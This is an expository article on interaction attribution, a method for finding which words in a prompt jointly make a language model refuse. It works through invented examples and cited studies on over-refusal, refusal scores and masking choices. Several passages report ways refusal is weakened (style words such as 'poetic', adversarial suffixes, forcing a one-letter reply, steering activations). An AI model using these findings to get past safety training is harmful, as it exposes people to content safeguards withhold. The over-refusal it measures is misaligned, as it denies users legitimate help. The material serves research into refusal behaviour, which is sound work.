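# Interaction attributions for finding which words in a prompt jointly cause a language model to refuse

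## Refusals, word combinations and the idea of attribution

An interaction attribution measures how far the combined effect of two or more words differs from the sum of their separate effects. When a language model refuses to answer a question, this measure can show whether a single word was enough to cause the refusal or whether it took a combination. Interaction attribution is a type of feature attribution, a family of methods that explain a single output of a model by dividing the credit for it among the parts of the input.

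### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a Mindful Modeler blog post, gives the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which splits into eight tokens because "Krusty" and "Krab" take two each. The most likely next token is "No", at about 36 per cent. A model produces a refusal by the same process as any other answer, when the prompt makes the tokens of an apology probable.

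Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a model that continues text, and developers then train it further to answer people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes post-training meant to make the assistant behave in line with the values in a document called Claude's constitution. A chat model also receives each message inside a chat template, a fixed wrapping of marker tokens that separates the user's turn from the assistant's. Users do not usually see the markers, but the model processes them along with the words.

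Safety training teaches a language model to refuse certain requests. In its simplest form, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the model until a refusal becomes the probable continuation. They often include harmless requests with ordinary answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. Company policy determines which requests the model should refuse. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), a public statement of how the company's models should behave, requires them to follow instructions except in categories that call for a refusal or a "safe completion".

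A refusal is a response in which the model declines to do what the user asked. Measuring refusals requires a more precise definition. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) counts a response as a refusal if it contains a sentence in which the assistant says that it cannot, will not or may not do what was asked. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of test prompts, has a separate class for partial refusals, such as a reply that warns against killing time at an airport and then lists ways to pass the time there. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. The opposite error is a harmful completion, which is a response that is toxic or that supplies content the developers trained the model to withhold.

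The two errors tend to trade off. In the XSTest experiments, Llama 2 with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) fully refused 38 per cent of 250 safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6 per cent, but it did not fully comply with any of 200 unsafe ones. Mistral's 7B model without a safety prompt answered nearly all the safe prompts and most of the unsafe ones. Those models date from 2023, and the rates have fallen a good deal since. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused but gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The separate classifiers that guard Fable 5.1 still block some benign uses. On cyber-related coding tests, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused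 more. Anthropic was testing its own products, though its findings on this point are not very favourable to them.

### Why a pair of words can matter more than either

"How do I kill my weeds?" and "How do I kill my neighbour?" differ only in their last word, and "neighbour" is harmless on its own. The second question is alarming because it combines "kill" with "neighbour". A list of forbidden words cannot handle this. If the list contains "kill", it blocks the question about weeds. If it contains "neighbour", it blocks a request for help thanking a neighbour. If it contains neither, it lets the dangerous question through.

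Röttger and colleagues built their test set around such contrasts. They wrote safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, then made each one unsafe with the smallest possible edit. For example, "kill a Python process" (stop a running program) became "kill a person". *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses the same kind of pair, such as blowing up a balloon or a house, and shooting a good photo or shooting someone. The benchmark in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) pairs strangling a tangled mess of Christmas lights with strangling a person.

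A model that uses the whole request should tell the members of each pair apart, but models do not always do so. Röttger and colleagues attribute the failures to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words and phrases, as if the model had learned to refuse whenever a prompt contains "killing". When they asked Llama 2 how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, it refused, even though its reply mentioned the video game.

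Safety training may explain this, and may also explain refusals triggered by words that are not alarming in themselves. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harm from harmful training requests while keeping the rest. For instance, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it and retrieving documents legally and securely. An "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 3.63 per cent of these cleaned-up requests before safety training, and all of them after training on harmful requests alone. When ordinary harmless data made up four-fifths of the training weight, the model still refused 71.37 per cent of them, and 45.38 per cent of rewordings that kept only the general purpose. The set-up is severe, and a keyword match decided what counted as a refusal, so the exact rates are a poor guide to commercial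 models. But the direction of the effect is clear enough to show that a model can learn to refuse in response to harmless words that appear alongside harmful ones.

Kim and Kim trace part of the problem to the stock apology that opens most refusals in training data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two versions of safety data, one with the apology and one with only the explanation of what is wrong with the request. The model answered 39 per cent of safe XSTest prompts when trained with the apology and 71 per cent when trained without it. Removing the apology left compliance with one set of harmful requests at 2 per cent and raised it from 2 to 6 per cent on another.

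Single words, then, do affect refusal on their own. The most direct measurement comes from Zhang and colleagues, who appended an unrelated harm word to prompts that eight models had otherwise answered. Refusal rose in every model, by between 10 and 49 percentage points. In harmless prompts that a model refused, they swapped one ordinary word for a synonym and refusal dropped by 3 to 28 points, while swapping an inert word changed it by at most 2. But averages over many prompts don't show how much a word's effect depends on the words around it. Measuring that for a given prompt requires varying at least two words at once.

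### Comparing scores on altered prompts

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines attribution as the problem of decomposing a single prediction into contributions from its features. Many attribution methods involve altering the input, running the model again, and comparing the new score with the original.

A feature is a unit of the prompt that the experimenter keeps or masks as a whole. It can be a token, a word, or a phrase such as "without getting caught". Masking a feature means removing its information, by deleting it or by replacing it with something neutral. Whatever takes its place is called the baseline. A coalition is a set of features left in the prompt while the others are masked. The value function v(S) gives the model's score when only the features in coalition S are present. The score can be anything computable from the model's output. *TokenSHAP*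 (2024) scores a partial prompt by how closely the wording of the model's reply resembles that of its reply to the full prompt. To explain a refusal, the natural score is the probability that the model refuses.

A hypothetical model refuses "How do I kill my neighbour?" with probability 0.90. The two features are "kill" and "neighbour", and the rest of the sentence stays fixed. The neutral replacements are "draw" for "kill" and "weeds" for "neighbour". Two features make four coalitions, so there are four prompts to run.

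| Features present | Prompt | Refusal probability (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | How do I draw my weeds? | 0.00 |
| "kill" | How do I kill my weeds? | 0.10 |
| "neighbour" | How do I draw my neighbour? | 0.00 |
| both | How do I kill my neighbour? | 0.90 |

Adding "neighbour" to the prompt about drawing changes nothing. Adding it to the prompt about killing raises the refusal probability from 0.10 to 0.90. The interaction is the difference between those two changes, 0.80 and 0.00. With A for "kill" and B for "neighbour":

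[v(AB) − v(A)] − [v(B) − v(neither)] = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

= 0.90 − 0.10 − 0.00 + 0.00 = 0.80

This quantity is a double difference because it subtracts one difference from another. The result is the same whichever word we start with. "Kill" adds 0.10 when "neighbour" is absent and 0.90 when it is present, so the gap is again 0.80. The last term, v(neither), is zero here, but it matters when the rest of the prompt causes some refusal by itself. v(A) and v(B) both include that amount, so subtracting them removes it twice, and v(neither) adds it back once.

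The interaction of 0.80 can also be read as the error in a prediction based only on the words' separate effects. On its own, "kill" raises the refusal probability by 0.10 and "neighbour" doesn't change it, so the predicted probability for the full question is 0.10. The actual probability is 0.90, which is 0.80 higher.

A positive interaction is called synergy. A negative one is called redundancy, and it appears when either word would have been enough to cause the refusal. Suppose the question is "How do I poison and strangle my neighbour?" and the probability of refusal is 0.90 with either verb alone, 0.95 with both and zero with neither. The interaction between the verbs is then 0.95 − 0.90 − 0.90 + 0.00 = −0.85. An interaction of zero means that the two words' effects add up, and both effects can still be large.

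Synergy between words is common in ordinary language. *Faith-Shap* (2022) develops one of several indices that extend the idea to longer inputs, and applies it to a film review whose writer was "completely blown away". The index scores the pair "blown" and "away" at 0.293 and "blown" alone at 0.146, while "away" alone is not in the top fifteen. This is roughly what an English speaker would expect, since "blown away" is an idiom.

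A first-order attribution is an explanation that gives one number to each feature and none to combinations of features. Shapley values, the best-known kind, have to divide a joint effect among the individual words, so the reader cannot tell from the result that the effect was joint.

### Words in the prompt and activations in the network

Much research on refusal instead studies the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes on the way to an output. The standard reference, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), finds that refusal depends on how far the activations lie along one direction in the space of possible values.

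Zhang and colleagues take a similar approach but start from words. They appended 24 harm words to 96 prompts, matching each harm word with a neutral one of the same length ("bomb" with "garden"), and averaged the differences in activations just before the answer begins to get a direction. Shifting the activations the opposite way on prompts with an inserted harm word lowered refusal by 9 to 28 points across the eight models.

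They also split the shift that a harm word causes in the model's internal state into a part common to all cases, a part due to the prompt, a part due to the word, and an interaction between prompt and word. In the model they used to develop the method, the common part accounts for 0.30 of the squared size of the shift, the prompt for 0.32 and the word for 0.15. That leaves roughly 0.23 for the interaction, so the same word moves the internal state differently in different prompts. However, this interaction is between a word and a whole prompt, and it concerns activations, so it does not show which two words of a question jointly raise the probability of a refusal.

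Attribution to input words needs no access to activations. Mindful Modeler points out that methods that alter the input and observe the new output require no knowledge of a model's architecture or weights. An outsider can therefore apply them to a commercial model by sending it altered prompts, though this takes many queries. The results describe only the model's behaviour. The 0.80 in the invented example measures how four edited prompts affect the refusal probability under one choice of stand-ins, but it doesn't show the mechanism that leads from prompt to refusal.

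### What the joint effect is good for

A second invented model also refuses the question about the neighbour with probability 0.90, but it refuses "How do I kill my weeds?" just as often and never refuses the two prompts about drawing. Its interaction is 0.90 − 0.90 − 0.00 + 0.00 = 0. The two models refuse the dangerous question equally often, but the double difference shows that the first responds to the verb together with its object, while the second responds to the verb alone. A developer would leave the first model alone and give the second more training examples of harmless uses of "kill", such as killing weeds, processes or time.

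Refusal rates vary with the words a benchmark's prompts happen to use, which makes auditing difficult. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that safety evaluations should control for vocabulary, and they offer a table of a model's sensitivity to each word for finding the words to which it overreacts. Such a table would help with the second invented model but little with the first, because "neighbour" has no effect by itself and "kill" has only a small one.

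Phrases raise the same issue. When a phrase such as "what steps" or "without getting caught" was behind a refusal, Zhang and colleagues deleted the whole phrase, and refusal fell by 4 to 50 points depending on the model. As they note, the deletion changes the request, so part of the drop may be the model responding correctly. Because the deletion treats the phrase as one feature, it also doesn't show whether "caught" alone would have produced the refusal or "without" was needed too.

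Harmful completions need the same check, but for words that lower refusal. Zhang and colleagues found that style words such as "poetic" and "whimsical" have this effect. Appending the ten strongest to 96 harmful prompts lowered refusal by about 19 points on average, compared with neutral words. That average doesn't show whether "poetic" weakens refusal of every kind of request or only some, which a developer needs to know to fix the weakness.

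## Turning a refusal or a harmful completion into a number

The value function v(S) must assign a number to every altered prompt, but a chat model outputs text. Researchers get the number from the probability of words that usually open a refusal, labels on finished answers, the model's activations, or ratings of how harmful an answer is. Because an interaction is a double difference of these numbers, a flaw in the scoring can look like an interaction between words.

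### The probability of a typical opening

Many chat models begin nearly all their refusals the same way, so *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* estimates how likely a model is to refuse from the first token of its answer. For each model family, it lists the tokens that tend to start a refusal and adds up their probabilities at that position. The list is just "I" for Llama 3, as in "I cannot", and "I" and "As" for Qwen, as in "I'm sorry" and "As an AI".

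This score takes little compute because the model processes each prompt once and doesn't write an answer. But someone has to draw up the list by hand, as *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) points out. The same paper describes an alternative in which developers train a model to begin refusals with a reserved token and use that token's probability as the score. The extra training changes the model, so this method is little help in explaining the refusals of a model somebody else has released.

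In some models, the first token of the response separates harmful from harmless requests well. *SDialog* (Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and analysing chat agents, reports average first-token probabilities for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. "I" had an average probability of 0.95 on harmful requests, while the most likely first token on harmless requests was "Here", at 0.26.

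In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) checked the proxy against written answers by sampling Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly on 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. Of the 3,713 refusals, 99.5 per cent began with "I", compared with 1.7 per cent of the 32,967 other answers. Refusals were rare, though, so about 13 per cent of the answers that began with "I" were not refusals. The check is also partly circular, because they counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot", and these phrases tend to start with "I".

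A single token is weak evidence of what follows. In ten refusals by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) examines, "sorry" is the third token, and the word that declines ("cannot", or the start of "can't" or "don't") is the seventh. A reply that begins "I'm sorry to hear that" and goes on to help has the same first three tokens. Words in the prompt can also change the opening directly. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually refused, Epifantsev and colleagues found that an instruction to reply with a single letter cut the probability of "I" from about 0.5 to 0.05. The model did answer in that case, but an instruction to open with a greeting might lower the score as much without making the model more likely to answer. With reasoning models, the first tokens may belong to the reasoning that precedes the answer. Epifantsev and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode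 off.

A longer opening is more specific. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so the log-probability is a sum:

log P("I can't") = log P("I") + log P("can", given "I") + log P("'t", given "I can")

This still takes only one pass per prompt, because the experimenter appends the opening and reads its probabilities. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used this score for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and compared it with labels on full answers to 11,000 prompts. The opening accounted for about 88 per cent of the refusals, but the log-probability reached an AUROC of only 0.764. This means that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one 76.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random scores.

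In the same paper, Habibi and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts the log-probability from the model's activations. On one set of prompts, the cut-off that best separated refused prompts from answered ones was about −28, which is a probability below one in a trillion. They think this reflects very low log-probabilities even on prompts the model refuses, which is hard to reconcile with an opening that covers most of its refusals. Anyone using the score in an attribution should first compare it with generated answers.

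Adding up the probabilities of several refusal openings catches more refusals than using just one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) does this with a fixed list, but the list includes "No,", which can also begin a helpful answer to a yes-or-no question. It also includes both "I cannot" and "I cannot fulfill this request". Every answer that opens with the longer phrase also opens with the shorter one, so the sum counts it twice and can in principle exceed 1.

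All these checks used complete prompts. Attribution involves scoring prompts with words missing or replaced, and a proxy that works on ordinary requests may fail on those. Generating and reading full answers for a sample of the coalitions would help catch such failures.

### Labels on finished answers

The direct way to measure refusal is to let the model answer several times and count the refusals. This needs no access to token probabilities, but it takes far more computation. Ten features make 1,024 coalitions, so sampling ten answers for each would mean generating and labelling 10,240 answers. A single answer per prompt is not quite enough, because the model can refuse a prompt one time and answer it the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that one sample misclassifies 7.6 per cent of prompts and recommends at least three. The remaining sampling error carries over into the interaction.

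The simplest labeller is a program that searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". These phrase lists become outdated as models change how they word refusals. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, collected 3,200 responses to harmful prompts from 16 models. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90 per cent of their refusals, but those released by early 2026 did so in 0 to 4 per cent. Across all the models, 10 per cent of refusals were implicit, meaning that the reader had to infer the refusal because the model never stated it directly. In 39 per cent of refusals, the model carried out a safer alternative, which a phrase search or a hasty reader could mistake for compliance. Some responses announce a refusal and then supply what the user asked for.

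A second language model can judge responses by their substance. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to judge whether the model had complied fully, partly or not at all, and it agreed with human labels on 95 of 100 responses. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.857. Habibi and colleagues report 0.934 for their own rubric, also on 100 examples. Both samples are small, but the agreement is good, and lists of refusal phrases such as "I can't" have no comparable support for a current model. However, GPT-5.5 refused to classify 0.5 per cent of the responses.

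Scoring refusals requires a rule for partial answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) has a judge rate how fully the model answered on a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 for a heavily hedged or indirect answer. The judge is told to ignore whether the answer is harmful, which keeps refusal separate from harm. But an average of 50 over several answers could mean that every answer was hedged, or that half were refusals and half were complete. Someone explaining refusals would want to know which, so it is better to keep the individual ratings.

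### Projection on a refusal direction

An experimenter with access to the weights can compute the score from a hidden state, which is the list of activations at one layer and one token position. The experimenter averages the hidden states for a set of harmful prompts, subtracts the average for harmless ones, and scales the result to length 1 to get a refusal direction r. The score of a prompt with hidden state h is the projection h · r, which measures how far h lies along r. Computing the score takes less than one full pass through the network, and the score varies smoothly even where every sampled answer is a refusal.

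*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that at layer 11 this projection cleanly separates harmful prompts the model refused from benign ones it answered. This is an easy test because the two groups differ in harmfulness as well as refusal. Steering the model away from the direction cut refusals of harmful prompts from 68 to 20 per cent, so the direction strongly affects refusal, but some refusals remain without it.

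The score also depends on which refusal direction is used. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. Pairs of categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones, and several pairs were close to 0. A word could therefore raise the projection on one refusal direction and barely change it on another. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found separate directions for refusing because the model lacks the knowledge and refusing for safety. When attribution involves deleting words, a deletion can leave a question the model cannot make sense of. The model may then refuse for lack of information, and a general refusal score would count that along with the safety refusals.

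The signal is also weaker in some models than in others. In Llama-3.1-8B, Epifantsev and colleagues measured cosines with the refusal direction of about 0.11 to 0.12 for questions the model usually refused, against 0.03 for benign ones. In Qwen3-8B, all the values were near zero. Even where the signal is clear, a given change in the projection does not correspond to a fixed change in the refusal rate, so a developer can't infer from an interaction of 0.5 in activation units how many more users would be refused.

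### Ratings of the harm in an answer

Explaining a harmful completion requires a score for the text the model wrote. A toxicity classifier measures abusive or hateful language, so it suits prompts that lead a model to produce insults, but it would probably give a low score to politely worded instructions for poisoning someone. Safety classifiers and language-model judges cover more kinds of harm, but they differ in how they separate harmful text from harmless text.

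Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight such evaluators on the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. The prompts were harmful requests with an adversarial suffix, a string of text that a program had optimised to stop the models from refusing. The share of responses judged harmful ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent, depending on the evaluator and the model. Agreement with one human annotator's labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.81 for a yes-or-no judge with written criteria to 0.21 for OpenAI's moderation classifier. Because the labels come from a single person, they are more a reference point than a ground truth.

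The evaluators agreed on the great majority of responses, which were plainly harmless. They split on 112, including 39 of the 48 that the annotator called harmful. This is a problem for attribution, because a harmful completion that needs explaining is likely to be one the evaluators disagree on. The measured rate of harm also depends on the cut-off. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and the rate was 4.6 per cent when scores of 3 and above counted as harmful, but 1.3 per cent when only scores of 5 did.

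OpenAI's classifier flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the annotator considered harmless, and 32 of them were refusals, mostly of requests to make bombs or weapons. The classifier's only input is the response, and the mention of a bomb triggers it. An attribution based on its score could therefore credit the word "bomb" with causing harmful output when the word had caused a refusal that repeated it.

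### Why refusal and harm need separate scores

On a fixed set of harmful requests, one minus the refusal probability roughly approximates a harm score, though a model that doesn't refuse may still write a joke, a useless answer or a safe substitute. The approximation fails in attribution because masking words can turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

In the example prompt "Write a poetic guide to poisoning my neighbour", one feature is "poetic", with "plain" as its baseline, and the other is "poisoning my neighbour", with "feeding my cat" as its baseline. The numbers in this example are invented.

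| Features present | Refusal | Harmful completion |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "poetic" | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "poisoning my neighbour" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| both | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The interaction for refusal is 0.4 − 0.0 − 0.9 + 0.0 = −0.5, because "poetic" weakens the refusal of the poisoning request. For harmful completion it is 0.1 − 0.0 − 0.1 + 0.0 = 0, because the extra answers are harmless verse. Using one minus the refusal probability to measure harm would give an interaction of +0.5 and wrongly suggest a weakness. It would also give the effect of the poisoning phrase the wrong sign. In the plain version, adding that phrase lowers the chance of a non-refusal from 1.0 to 0.1 but raises the chance of harm from 0.0 to 0.1.

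Models also appear to represent harmfulness and refusal separately internally. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden states at two positions in three chat models. At the last token of the user's request, accepted harmful requests mostly resembled refused harmful ones. At the last token of the chat template, they resembled accepted harmless ones. Refused harmless requests mostly resembled accepted harmless ones at the first position and refused harmful ones at the second.

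They then asked the models whether harmless prompts, such as one about killing the lights in a room, could cause harm. Pushing the hidden state along the harmfulness direction changed the models' answer to "Yes", but pushing it along the refusal direction left the answer at "No", which is both the correct answer and a typical refusal word. This suggests that a projection on the refusal direction is a poor measure of whether the model registers a request as harmful. The definition of the score also has to include the token position.

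### How the scale creates or removes an interaction

Even with a perfect measure of refusal, we still have to choose the scale on which to subtract scores. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* converts its first-token probability p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds are 0 when p is 0.5, negative below that and positive above, and they have no upper or lower limit. The conversion spreads out probabilities that are close together near 0 or 1, and it also changes which words count as interacting.

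The measured interaction between two words depends on the scale used to score refusal. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are −6 when neither word is present, and each word adds 4 whether or not the other is present. On the log-odds scale, the interaction is 2 − (−2) − (−2) + (−6) = 0. If the same four scores are converted to probabilities, the interaction is 0.881 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.002, or about +0.64.

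| Scale | Neither word | Either word alone | Both words | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log-odds | −6 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| probability | 0.002 | 0.119 | 0.881 | +0.64 |
| log-probability | −6.0 | −2.1 | −0.1 | −1.9 |
| yes or no, with a cut-off at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The log-probability row is negative because the first word multiplies the probability of refusal by about 48, while the second can multiply it by only about 7 before the probability nears 1. An experimenter would call these words redundant using the score of Habibi and colleagues, but synergistic using refusal rates.

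On the probability scale, the interaction also depends on the rest of the prompt. If the surrounding words put the log-odds of refusal at −4, the same two words have an interaction of 0.982 − 0.500 − 0.500 + 0.018 = 0. If the surrounding words put the log-odds at −2, the interaction is about −0.64, because either word alone is nearly enough to cause a refusal.

Probability is the right scale for measuring what users experience, such as how many more refusals a pair of words causes than the words cause separately. On that scale, the +0.64 is a real effect. Log-odds are better for testing whether the model treats the pair as more than its two words. The network's last step turns unbounded scores into probabilities, and this can by itself produce an interaction between words whose effects on the scores simply add up. But log-odds magnify changes nobody would notice. A rise in refusal probability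 from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts as much as a rise from 0.50 to 0.91. Log-odds are also undefined at probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so they can't be calculated when none or all of ten sampled answers are refusals, unless the experimenter adjusts the counts.

Sometimes the sign of the interaction doesn't depend on this choice. If word B has no effect on its own, v(B) equals v(neither), and the interaction reduces to v(AB) − v(A), which has the same sign on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. This applies to the question about killing a neighbour, because "neighbour" changed nothing in the prompt about drawing. If we replace the two zeros in that example with 0.002, the interaction is still 0.80 in probability and about 4.4 in log-odds.

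## Choosing the words to vary and what replaces them

To compute the double difference for "kill" and "neighbour", someone must first choose these two words as the features and "draw" and "weeds" as their replacements. Either choice can change the size of an interaction, or remove it, even when the model stays the same.

### Tokens, words, phrases or sentences

Language models process tokens, but different models can split the same word differently. Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B has a single token for it, so an attribution over tokens would give the word two numbers in the first model and one in the second. For this reason, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used whole words as features when they measured interactions in 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*.

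Using single words as features works well for questions about vocabulary, such as whether "kill" needs "neighbour" to cause a refusal. Using phrases works well for expressions that carry their meaning as a unit. It also takes much less computation, because every extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. One prompt used by Qin and colleagues lists characters from The X-Files and asks which are bald or balding. Treating each of the request's 30 words as a feature would give more than a billion coalitions. They merged names such as "Walter Skinner" and the phrase "bald or balding" into single features and omitted minor words, leaving 13 features and 8,192 coalitions.

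Merging words hides any interaction between them. If "kill my neighbour" is one feature, the 0.80 from the running example becomes part of that feature's effect, and the result doesn't show that "kill" alone had little effect. An experimenter should merge only words whose joint effect is not in question.

Whole sentences work well as the units to vary in long prompts, since removing one usually leaves the others grammatical. Varying them can show whether a preamble about writing a novel weakens the refusal of the request that follows, but not which word of the preamble is responsible. A reasonable approach is to start with sentences and then split the ones that affect refusal. This can miss words whose effects cancel, because a sentence with no overall effect may contain one word that raises refusal and another that lowers it.

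### What stays fixed

Most studies vary only some of the words in a prompt. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) presents ConceptX, an attribution method designed to credit only words with substantial meaning. A parser picks out the content words, and a filter can then rank them by their number of links in ConceptNet, a large database of relations between concepts. Articles, prepositions and other function words always stay in the prompt.

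Such filters can exclude words that matter for refusal. Amara and colleagues describe adjectives as content words, but they list only nouns, verbs, proper nouns and adverbs for extraction. A program that followed the list would never score "poetic", one of the style words that Zhang and colleagues found to lower refusal. For open-ended prompts, Qin and colleagues do not vary any word on a standard stop-word list, which includes "not".

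The double difference cancels a fixed word's own contribution, but any interaction between a fixed word and a feature becomes part of that feature's effect. For example, the 0.10 for "kill" is its effect after "How do I", and it could be different after "In my novel, the hero wants to".

The chat template needs care, especially the marker tokens that follow the user's message. Zhao and colleagues removed these tokens and gave three models harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used test set.

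| Model | Refusals with closing tokens | Refusals without them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 98.0% | 81.3% |

They suggest that a model may not form its refusal until it processes the closing tokens. The network can draw on the whole request at those positions, and safety training may have tied the decision to them. Some of the drop could have a simpler cause. Without a marker to end the user's turn, a model may continue the user's message. Zhao and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which such a continuation would lack. Either way, a prompt without its template does not test the model as people use it.

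Template tokens should therefore normally stay in place. If the closing marker were a feature, it would probably interact with nearly every harmful word, because refusal depends on the word and the marker together. That finding would be true of the network but of little use to a developer who wants to know which words in the request matter. Half of all coalitions would also lack the marker, so half of the scores would come from a format outside the model's chat training. The exception is a study of the template itself, like the one by Zhao and colleagues.

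Small details of a template's format can affect interactions even when the template is left intact. Qin and colleagues put the same multiple-choice questions into five templates that differed only in details such as whether they used "Answer:" or "ANSWER::", and scored the log-odds of the correct answer. When switching templates changed a model's answer, about half of the larger interactions reversed sign, and between 2.7 and 6.8 per cent kept their sign and approximate size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the larger interactions reversed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

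Interactions among a few words were more stable under format changes than those among many. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" lowered the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" only from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. This is encouraging for studying pairs, but none of these scores measured refusal. A careful experimenter would repeat the measurement under a few harmless format changes before attributing an interaction to the words alone.

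### Deleting a word or leaving a gap

The simplest way to mask a word is to delete it, which shows how the model would respond if the user had left the word out. This is a sensible test for some words. For example, "Write a poetic guide to poisoning my neighbour" is still grammatical without "poetic", and the request is the same. But deleting "not" from "I do not want to hurt him" reverses the meaning, and deleting "neighbour" from "How do I kill my neighbour?" leaves the incomplete sentence "How do I kill my?". Deletion also shortens the prompt and moves every later word to an earlier position.

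Suppose the invented model refuses "How do I kill my?" with probability 0.70, whereas it refused the question about weeds with probability 0.10. The prompts about drawing still score zero, and so does "How do I draw my?". The interaction becomes

0.90 − 0.70 − 0.00 + 0.00 = 0.20

instead of 0.80. The model is exactly the same. With the object missing, it may respond to the fragment as a probable threat, or it may decline because it cannot tell what the user wants. In both cases, the experimenter has measured the effect of a broken sentence along with the effect of removing "neighbour". Someone who saw only the 0.20 might conclude that "kill" causes most of the refusal by itself and set about retraining the wrong behaviour.

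Replacing a masked word with a placeholder token keeps the word's place in the prompt. Qin and colleagues use the token that a model's vocabulary reserves for unknown text, if it has a suitable one, and otherwise the padding token, which software uses to bring prompts in a batch to the same length. This tests how the model responds when something occupies the word's place but its content is missing. The replacement preserves word order, and it also preserves the prompt's length if the placeholder takes up as many tokens as the word did.

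The drawback is that a chat model has probably seen few such tokens in the middle of a sentence. Qin and colleagues assert that their method introduces no artefacts from unfamiliar inputs, but they do not test this, and their list of placeholders gives some reason to doubt it. For many Qwen models, the placeholder is also the end-of-text token. For Qwen3-8B it is a padding token meant for visual input, and for one Llama variant it is the end-of-turn token. Placing an end-of-turn token inside the user's message is risky when studying refusal, because refusal can depend on such tokens.

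Software normally hides padding tokens from the rest of the network, so replacing a word with padding resembles deleting it while keeping the other words in their original positions. If the padding tokens stay visible, the model processes them as part of the message. The two versions can give different scores, so it matters which one the experimenter ran.

### Putting another word in its place

Filling the gap with a neutral word keeps the prompt closer to ordinary text. The simplest version uses one fixed word for each part of speech, such as "thing" for all nouns. It measures only how refusal changes when "thing" replaces "neighbour", and anyone can reproduce it exactly. But one word rarely suits every sentence. "How do I kill my thing?" is grammatical but vague. If the fixed verb is "do", replacing "kill" gives "How do I do my neighbour?", which a model might refuse for reasons unrelated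 to violence. The fixed word may also take up more or fewer tokens than the original, which shifts the positions of later words.

ConceptX instead replaces each masked word with an alternative, written by GPT-4o mini, that fits the context but carries as little meaning as possible. The rest of the sentence stays the same, so its grammar and word order are preserved. This tests whether the model would still refuse a sentence of the same form with a harmless word in that position. "Weeds" in the running example is a substitute of this kind, chosen by hand.

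Amara and colleagues acknowledge that semantic neutrality is ambiguous, and GPT-4o mini, which has had its own safety training, may favour especially mild replacements. They therefore offer a second version that takes antonyms from a lexical database, which makes the choice reproducible. But replacing a word with its antonym is a poor substitute for removing its meaning. Replacing "kill" with "save" measures the contrast between killing and saving, which may be larger than the effect of removing the idea of killing. Some words, such as "neighbour", also have no obvious antonym.

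The substitute matters so much because the method compares the original word with it. In the running example, the two prompts about drawing score zero whatever their object, so the interaction is 0.90 minus the refusal probability of the prompt that keeps "kill" and masks "neighbour".

| In place of "neighbour" | Prompt that keeps "kill" | Refusal probability (invented) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
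| "weeds" | How do I kill my weeds? | 0.10 | 0.80 |
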